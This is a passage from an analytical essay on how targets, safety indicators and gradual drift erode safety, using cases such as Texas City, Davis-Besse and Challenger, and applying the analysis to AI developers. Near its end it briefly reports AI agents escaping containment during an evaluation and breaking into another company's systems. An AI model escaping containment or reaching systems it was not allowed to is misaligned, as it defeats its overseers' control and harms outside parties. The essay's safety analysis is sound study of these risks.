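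Better evidence that haste causes harm comes from dates that aren't official deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

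Hard cases have no obvious reason to finish just before a holiday, so the objection about doubtful drugs applies less to this comparison. It still applies somewhat, because reviewers choose which files to finish before they leave. The surges also occurred without explicit quotas or incentives. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators try to meet internal production targets tied to the calendar. Reviewers may therefore favor work that can be counted even if nobody rewards them for it, and repealing the official deadlines would not necessarily end the rush.

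### What patients gained from faster review

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Part of the drop came from hiring, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, and a larger staff can work faster without taking less care. By 2008 the fees covered about half of what the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

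A patient with a fatal illness may die while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that would have helped, and nobody records that death as a safety problem. In a 2005 working paper, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the law was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety at no more than about 56,000. They reached the first figure by converting an estimate of economic benefit into years of life, not by counting patients saved, and the second leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the law may well have helped patients on balance, which Carpenter and colleagues also consider possible.

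The deadlines could therefore have been worthwhile even if they crowded out some care. In the model's terms, the FDA before 1992 may have been putting too little effort into speed. That would not justify every rush to meet a deadline, since patients lose little when a review runs two weeks over to settle a warning label. The FDA seems to have accepted this to some extent, and in spring 2008 it began to apply its time goals less strictly.

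### The dispute over goal setting

Psychologists have argued over whether measured targets generally crowd out other work. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built one of the field's best-known theories on experiments in which people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best. *Goals Gone Wild*, a 2009 paper by Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues, criticized the way managers applied this finding. It argued that goals narrow attention, so people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, and that goals encourage excessive risk and cheating.

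In one proofreading experiment, students told to correct a particular kind of error were more likely to miss others than students told to do their best. The students had no bonus at stake and no reason to cheat, so the experiment supports the claim that a goal can displace other work by drawing attention away from it.

The most vivid safety example that Ordóñez and her colleagues gave was the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford designed in a hurry to strict limits on weight and price. Its fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. They blamed the goals for the safety checks that Ford's managers skipped. The Pinto is weaker evidence, since Ford was also competing with makers of small imported cars, and a single case chosen because it ended badly cannot show how often strict goals do harm.

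Locke and Latham replied in the same journal that their critics had relied on anecdotes and neglected a very large body of research. They accepted that goals can fail, but blamed managers for setting the wrong ones. They plainly had more studies supporting them, but many of those studies measured performance on tasks that had a goal, where the multitask model also predicts improvement. To find crowding out, a researcher has to measure the work that had no goal, as the proofreading experiment did.

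The two sides disagree more about how often managers choose goals badly than about what goals do. Measured work is likely to crowd out other work when both compete for the same hours and nobody notices for a long time that the other work isn't being done. This is often true of safety checks. In a sales office where customers complain within the week, a manager can see the neglect and correct it.

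Managers can also influence behaviour without targets. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises research after Kerr for reducing the reward system to pay plans and largely ignoring the other ways companies influence behaviour. Training and professional pride may keep a drug reviewer careful under a deadline, and a company can hire engineers who would check the grille even if nobody counted the checks. These influences are hard to observe from outside, so nobody knows how much pressure they can withstand.

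If a goal leads people to neglect something important, the obvious remedy is to set a goal for the neglected thing too. For safety, this means counting something that happens more often than disasters do.

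## When a safety indicator becomes the target

Safety managers call a measure of past harm, such as the heater company's count of house fires, a lagging indicator. A leading indicator, such as the share of the company's thermostats that stick in factory tests, measures the condition of the safeguards.

The line between leading and lagging indicators is less clear in practice. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, showed that two influential publications used the terms inconsistently. A gas leak that hurts nobody can count as lagging, because a pipe has already failed, or as leading, because it may warn of an explosion. Hopkins thought the label mattered little and cared more about whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate.

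He put more weight on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and major releases, while personal safety concerns everyday work hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents. These everyday hazards cause most injuries and deaths, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company manages them. Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge the risk of a crash by how often an airline's staff get hurt at work.

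### What a clean record can show

A single plant may run for decades without an explosion, so an explosion count of zero is weaker evidence of process safety than it looks.

Suppose 3,000 of the heater company's new heaters have been in homes for a winter and none has caught fire. If each heater has the same chance p of catching fire, independently of the others, the probability of a winter without fires is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. When p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 5%. A higher p would make such a winter even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the upper bound on the fire rate at 95% confidence.

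The general version is known as the rule of three. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The heater company's record is therefore compatible with a perfectly safe heater and with one that would start 1,000 fires each winter if a million households bought it.

By the same rule, a refinery that has gone 30 years without a major explosion could still have about a one in ten chance of one each year. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 years without a major explosion. No single plant will run that long, but a hundred similar plants could together accumulate those years in three decades. The rule also assumes a constant risk, so it understates the risk at a plant whose pipes are wearing out.

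Hopkins therefore advises companies whose disasters are too rare to count to count the events that precede them, going back along the chain only until they find something frequent enough. At a large refinery, that might mean counting leaks.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about eight feet. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed fifteen contractors working in and around nearby trailers and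 injured another 180 people.

The refinery had been doing well on the measure BP watched most closely, the recordable injury rate, which is a standard American count of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Its rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 the site's managers told a visiting BP executive that it was their best ever. But the rate leaves out deaths, and three workers died there in 2004, two of them from burns when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe they were opening. Hopkins reports that BP still made an extra payment to the whole workforce that year because the injury rate had improved.

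Half of the site's bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the formula. The refinery also kept figures that were better indicators of explosion risk, but they had little or no effect on anybody's pay.

| Measure at Texas City | In the bonus formula? | Change from 2002 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | Yes | Improved to a reported "best ever" |
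| Process safety tasks completed | Until 2003 | Fell from 95% to 79% |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | No | Rose from 399 a year to 607 |

The refinery's process safety manager said that completion of the tasks had fallen since the measure was removed from the bonus formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks would predict this decline, but the constant pressure on managers to spend less could have delayed the work regardless of what the bonus rewarded.

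Hopkins suggests that a tenth of a bonus could influence people because the praise that comes with a bonus matters as well as the money. He infers from the low injury rate that the scheme worked, but some of the credit may belong to a large programme at the site in which workers watched one another for unsafe acts, with 48,000 observations in 2004. That programme did not usually examine equipment or management, so it would have done little to prevent an explosion.

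There is fairly direct evidence that the injury rate misled executives who could have intervened. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel concluded BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety. British regulators had already warned BP against relying on such figures after accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

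The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, used a similar proxy by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations there.

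But BP's managers also had warnings that did not depend on the injury rate. An internal study in 2002 raised serious concerns about a major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. In January 2005 consultants reported that workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

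These warnings competed with figures from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries on cost and efficiency. BP used the figures to judge Texas City's competitive position and set its goals, but they did not include process safety. They showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so in 2004 the site's managers adopted a target of closing the 25% gap. Solomon also ranked the refinery 79th of 82 in the country that year for the time its equipment was available to run. An old plant in poor repair might well need to spend more than its rivals, but the extra spending looked like waste in a cost comparison.

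A bad indicator only partly explains the Texas City disaster. BP also had a better indicator, its count of leaks, but didn't change course when that count rose by half.

### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had built more safeguards into its ratings than BP had. From April 2000 it rated each nuclear plant on inspection findings and on indicators the operator reported, such as failures of important systems, unplanned changes in power and leaks of reactor coolant. Green meant acceptable performance, while white, yellow and red marked increasingly serious problems. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio received only green ratings until March 2002. Its owner, FirstEnergy, then found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid.

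The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and several had cracked and let the water out. Leaking coolant often flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do not corrode steel, but if the acid stays liquid, it can eat through carbon steel quickly. At Davis-Besse it had gone through the six-inch lid to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged and begun to crack. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. The NRC later estimated, with many caveats, that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

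The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and left many signs. Unidentified leakage had once run at about 0.06 gallons a minute, but after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons. Because this was still below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, NRC staff did not see a significant safety concern. Plant staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and came to treat this as routine maintenance.

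The rating system made some of these signs harder to see. Inspectors had noted leakage, acid and rust in earlier reports, but these notes disappeared when the new rules limited reports to matters of more than minor significance. The plant also faced fewer inspections and questions because of its good standing. A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector at the plant a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not recall seeing the photographs and said he would not have thought them significant.

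Still, the NRC's blind spot predated the colour ratings, since it had also considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the previous system. The agency was short of staff in the region, and its inspectors at the plant had not learned what rust and boric acid on a reactor lid might mean.

### The negotiated shutdown

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to snap off. That August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy wanted to keep its reactor running until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close it, but then agreed with the company to a shutdown on 16 February.

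The NRC's Inspector General found that the delay in the shutdown was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He added that the delay was in keeping with one of the NRC's own performance goals, which was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulates.

Meserve (2003), who chaired the commission, rejected the finding on its behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He wrote that the staff considered cost only once they were satisfied about safety, and that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that the plant could run until February. The cracks FirstEnergy later found were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

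Meserve is right about the hole, but the staff's prediction coming true does not show that they had good grounds for it. GAO's expert consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate, which understated the danger. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepts. GAO also found so little documentation that it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

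The delay lasted less than seven weeks, and the acid had been causing damage for much longer. The delay is therefore better evidence of how cost can influence a safety decision than of what caused the damage. One owner's wish to avoid an early shutdown is also not enough to establish whether nuclear market reform made plants less safe.

### What the NRC changed

The NRC required operators to examine reactor lids more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and cracking. It also lists changes to its safety culture reviews, meant to show sooner when an operator has stopped putting safety first. The Inspector General, Bell (2004), noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC staff had described their own oversight during the 2000 shutdown as an institutional failure.

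In May 2004, GAO judged that severe corrosion of another reactor lid was unlikely soon, but that the NRC's assessment process still could not detect early signs of declining safety. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect them. The NRC disagreed, arguing that collecting this kind of information would draw it into managing the plants.

Better training helps inspectors find a known kind of damage, but it does not show that the indicators predict trouble. To show that, researchers would have to compare each plant's ratings with what happened there in later years. Davis-Besse counts as one clear miss. The United States had 104 licensed reactors in 2004 and very few serious events, so even a useless set of indicators could go for years without another miss. Green ratings show that inspectors reported nothing serious and that no indicator crossed its limit, but not that the plant is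 sound.

### Gaming leading indicators

The usual remedy after Texas City was to measure process safety and reward it. The Baker Panel recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' pay to process safety goals. CCPS, an industry body for chemical process safety, drew up common measures, partly in response to the inquiries. Companies can use these measures to compare themselves with one another, which also gives them a reason to want good figures.

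Hopkins supported such incentives but warned that they encourage people to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. Counts of safety activity are especially vulnerable because managers can often raise the quantity by lowering the quality, without being dishonest. They can complete more tasks from an audit by doing each one less thoroughly, or train more workers by shortening the course. An AI developer that counts the safety benchmarks it has run faces the same temptation.

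The 95% completion rate at Texas City in 2002 is somewhat doubtful, because the bonus formula still rewarded completion then and some tasks may have been marked complete without being properly done. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found many examples of this before the explosion. Staff had signed off the placing of trailers near the vent stack without any significant hazard analysis, and had marked critical start-up steps as complete when nobody had done them.

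Hopkins considers failure rates, such as the share of alarms that do not work, harder to distort because understating them takes some dishonesty. But people may not report problems if they expect punishment. BP's 2005 plan for the site listed as one of its main risks that staff were leaving some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences. Three of eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system were not in any BP database.

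Inspection is a partial check on indicators, because an inspector can look at the valves themselves instead of the percentage marked as checked. In 2003 BP's own auditors found Texas City's equipment in poor condition and its safety tasks overdue, which the injury rate could not have shown. The NRC had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant and combined their findings with the indicators, but it still missed the corrosion. This was partly because good ratings reduced the amount of inspection, so the inspections depended on the ratings they were supposed to check. A regulator could avoid this by choosing some plants at random for close inspection, including those with perfect ratings.

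As with the Ford Pinto, two cases that went badly cannot show how often indicators and inspection work well together. Inspection also achieves little if managers can put off the repairs. When BP's auditors reported the poor condition of the Texas City refinery, the site responded by citing measures in the 2005 budget, which was more than a year away.

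## How accepted limits loosen by small steps

Staff at Davis-Besse cleaned up acid deposits so often that they came to treat the job as routine, and acid ate through the reactor lid without anyone deciding to let it. Safety researchers call this gradual movement towards the limit of safe operation "drift", and several have tried to explain why it happens among competent people who want to avoid accidents.

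### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Much of this work builds on Rasmussen's model in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: one where the organisation fails economically, one where the workload becomes more than staff will accept, and one where the work stops being safe.

Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, which moves practice away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overwork. Both of these steady pressures tend to push the variations towards the boundary where accidents happen.

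People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection. Suppose a factory runs a dangerous process 100 times a year, and an accident happens only if an alarm and a relief valve fail together. If each fails independently once in 100 runs, accidents will happen about once a century on average. Staff then test the alarm less often, and it begins to fail once in ten runs. Accidents will now happen about once every ten years on average, but most years will still pass without one. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences tend to decay when pressure on costs dominates. He added that whether one person's action is safe depends on which other defences people have already neglected.

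Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. Managers had transferred the ship to a route where the berth didn't suit it, trucks were carrying excess loads, passenger numbers were too high and the crew was short of time. People in separate departments had made these choices at different times, and none of them could easily see how they combined. Rasmussen thought that if the immediate cause of such an accident had been absent, another would very likely have set it off later.

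He had doubts about two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up any extra margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. A campaign counters the pressure on costs only while it runs. He preferred to make the boundary visible, so that people know how close they are to it and can practise recovering.

Rasmussen is less convincing on where the pressure comes from. He blamed an aggressive, competitive environment for a list of disasters that included Chernobyl, a Soviet state power station with no commercial rivals. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his ideas into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift he described. The simulation tests the logic of his model but provides no evidence about real organisations.

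### Three later accounts of drift

Rasmussen's model describes which way practice moves, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why the people involved see nothing wrong. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, a group comes to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. The group's idea of normal changes, so its members believe they are still working safely.

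In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook examined how several groups can drift separately. He studied the events of April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He attributed the shootdown to practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. For example, the rules had fighters sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it, but the helicopter crews had long been going in first. Such adaptations did little harm while the groups rarely had to work closely together. When they suddenly had to, each assumed that the others were following the original rules.

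Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasizes how long drift can last and how regulators take part in it. One case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. The threads on a part that controlled the tail had worn away for lack of grease. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the part every 300 to 350 flight hours. With the regulator's acceptance, the airline lengthened the interval in several steps, none of them drastic, to about 2,550 hours by 1996. An auditor who checked only for official acceptance of the schedule would have found nothing wrong.

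### O-ring erosion before Challenger

Vaughan developed her idea from the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings in a joint of one of its solid rocket boosters had failed to seal, and hot gas burned through.

Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that hot gas could erode the rings. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes reconstructing their decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers discovered damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and flew again. When the shuttle came back, the decision became a precedent for the next one, and so they came to accept more and more erosion.

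According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also tried repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and these seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Tests reassured them too, showing that an O-ring would still seal after losing about three times as much material as erosion had removed so far. NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. He thought erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint, and that it could not be used as evidence of safety.

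Feynman also accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, because she found that the engineers had followed the rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985. Vaughan learned that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review before a flight, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception allowed after that review. If she is right, checking whether people had followed procedure would not have prevented the accident.

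Money influenced which problems got attention. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences.

The review system could have caught the mistake, but Vaughan argues that it suffered from structural secrecy, in which an organisation's layers and division of labour can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. At the lowest level of NASA's flight reviews, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. By the time the risk assessment reached the top, it filled two pages, took ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety regulators visited only occasionally and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

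### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather on the way, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

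Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Normally they had to prove a launch safe. Evidence on a new danger is usually thin, so whichever side has to prove its case tends to lose.

The engineers' evidence looked weak that night. They had seen the worst leakage past a seal on the 53°F flight, but also damage on a flight at 75°F. Among the flights with damage, temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission later added the flights without damage, the link between cold and damage became obvious.

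| Temperature of the O-rings at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This comparison needs the undamaged flights because only they show that warm launches usually went well. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the flight records to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31°F.

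### A deadline and falling foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, although the design requirements did not allow it. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter.

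The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described a new schedule pressure. The International Space Station was far over budget, and NASA needed to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. NASA's leaders promised that Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American section, would launch on 19 February 2004. The date became a test of whether the agency and its managers could be trusted. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the launch date.

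In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck a booster. If managers had classified the strike as an in-flight anomaly, they would have had to resolve it before the next flight. They assigned a study instead, and the shuttle flew twice before the study was due. The board concluded that the Node 2 date had influenced this decision. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers wanted proof that the pictures were necessary. The board remarked that engineers once again had to prove that something was unsafe.

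Like the heater company's launch bonus, the Node 2 date measured progress accurately but did not measure safety. It can't explain why NASA began accepting foam strikes, because NASA had been doing so for two decades before it set the date. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report comparing Columbia with Challenger, so Columbia is weaker support for her theory than it seems.

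### Experiments on near misses

If Vaughan is right, people should tend to treat a lucky escape as good news. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only chance saved it from failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

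In a second set of studies, people who had learned of earlier near misses were more likely to choose a risky option than people who had not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Safe flights can justify a little reassurance because they provide some information about the risk. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that an eroding seal is harmless and that it destroys one flight in 20. After seven safe flights with erosion, the probability that the seal is dangerous should fall from 50% to 0.95⁷ / (1 + 0.95⁷), or 41%. That justifies slightly less worry, but the risk is still far too high to dismiss. If the engineer already knew the odds of failure, the safe flights should not change the estimate.

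*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found the same tendency in scenarios about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they interpreted it as one that almost happened. Expertise does not seem to prevent the mistake. In related studies reported by Newswise, professional risk experts also took fewer precautions after a near miss.

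Most of this evidence comes from individuals responding to written scenarios, whereas organisations have procedures that might correct individual errors. Evidence from real missions suggests that leaders can influence whether people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. People recognised near misses more often when NASA's leaders emphasised the project's importance and gave safety more weight relative to goals such as efficiency.

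### Hindsight and selection

Knowing the outcome makes it easy for investigators to pick out the warnings that mattered, and Vaughan found that the presidential commission had done this. It reported that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the booster design unacceptable in 1977. But Ray had written in his memo that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he later worked on a team that made changes he had proposed. The commission also heard from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch, but not from the other eight on the call. Before the accident, more than 700 shuttle components, including the boosters, were in the same risk category.

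Vaughan also wrote knowing the outcome, and some people think she was too kind to the managers. Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The sociologist Charles Perrow complained that she had put culture in the place of power. None of the other participants who read her draft disputed its conclusions, but an account without wrongdoers would have suited many of them. She has evidence against the idea that NASA would launch whatever the risk. The agency had already delayed *Challenger* three times, and the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. Her critics and supporters can agree that NASA accepted erosion step by step, even if they disagree about what happened the night before the launch.

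A more serious problem is that researchers study Challenger and Flight 261 because they ended in disaster. Rasmussen wrote that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and often have good reasons. If nine in ten organisations gradually loosen their rules, investigators will find loosened rules before almost every disaster, whether or not the loosening made it more likely. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that didn't.

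More studies do not necessarily solve this. In 2023 Sedlar and colleagues published a qualitative review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found consistent evidence of normalisation in every sector, which makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to NASA. But the review covered work that applied the concept, and researchers who look for normalised deviance may well find it. The review therefore provides little evidence about how common drift is or how much it raises the risk of an accident.

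The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can count an accident as confirmation and explain a decade without accidents as drift that has not yet reached the limit. A fair test would track the condition of safeguards at many organisations before anyone knew which of them would have accidents. Rasmussen's model implies that safeguards should decay faster where pressure on costs is greater, so a finding that they did not would be evidence against the model.

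### Can an organisation avoid drifting?

Perrow had his own reason to doubt that good management could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that nobody has time to intervene. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in such systems. Unlike Vaughan's claim, his applies even where standards have not slipped.

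Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and found remarkably few serious accidents despite the dangerous work. They attributed this to constant training, backup systems, attention to small errors and letting junior staff make urgent decisions. On an aircraft carrier, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing. If this high-reliability school is right, an organisation can resist drift for decades.

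The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, so he expected the record to favour the high-reliability school, but he found a long list of close calls. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a safety system created the danger. A guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer drove out to stop them. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to hide or reinterpret such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better.

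La Porte replied that his group had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed they would be free of accidents. The two sides also interpret close calls differently. Sagan sees each one as a disaster prevented by luck, but the officer on the runway could equally count as a last defence that worked. By the rule of three, a few decades without a disaster cannot settle the matter. The Berkeley group did find organisations that kept up expensive precautions for years, so drift is not inevitable over the periods that matter to a manager. But those organisations had unusual advantages, such as a navy's ability to cancel a day's flying to train its crews without losing customers.

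### Carrying the theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers have the same weaknesses as the organisations in earlier disasters. They draw on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They say they chose these cases because they are thoroughly documented, and that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

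Of the arguments Barkett and colleagues make, the one about past success is the easiest to apply. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no disaster after release, a developer may take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. The developer then starts from the same standard for the next model, even though that model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as precedent and asking for fresh evidence of safety each time. They go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat an absence of disaster as evidence of safety. It is evidence, though weak, and it becomes weaker when the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

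There is less support for the claim that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted just as it did at NASA. The works cited for it include a 2014 book and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, both too old to show how companies decide on releases today. The cited public statements by safety researchers who left these companies are first-hand evidence, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

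Barkett and colleagues mention OpenAI's report that in July 2026 AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that a safeguard failed, but it would count as normalisation only if it followed a series of smaller escapes that OpenAI had learned to tolerate.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with engineering is imperfect in other ways. Engineers could measure the depth of erosion on an O-ring, whereas AI researchers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is normal or a warning. AI developers also know far more about this kind of risk than NASA did in 1986, though knowing about it may not be enough. Finally, deviance requires an existing standard, and a young industry has few, so common practice can become the standard without anyone having relaxed an earlier one.

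The companies' safety frameworks provide a written starting point for comparison. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalisation. The test is promising because anyone can run it on public documents before a disaster happens. It will not always give a clear answer, since a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and a source of new information about risk.

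## Whether competition makes companies less safe

Competitive pressure may lead companies to cut precautions, but a company whose products fail can also lose customers to competitors. Theory helps show when each effect should be stronger, and researchers have looked for both effects among airlines, nuclear plants and vehicle inspectors.

### Two companies and one test

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful AI development as a collective action problem. Companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Whether trust can solve such a problem depends on the payoffs.

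Suppose the heater company has one rival, and each must decide whether to put its new model through the 500-hour test. The table shows the heater company's profit in millions of dollars under two sets of invented numbers. The rival's profits are the same with the roles reversed.

| Heater company | Rival | Profit in a prisoner's dilemma | Profit in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 3 | 3 |
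| Tests | Skips the test | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the test | Tests | 4 | 2 |
| Skips the test | Skips the test | 1 | 1 |

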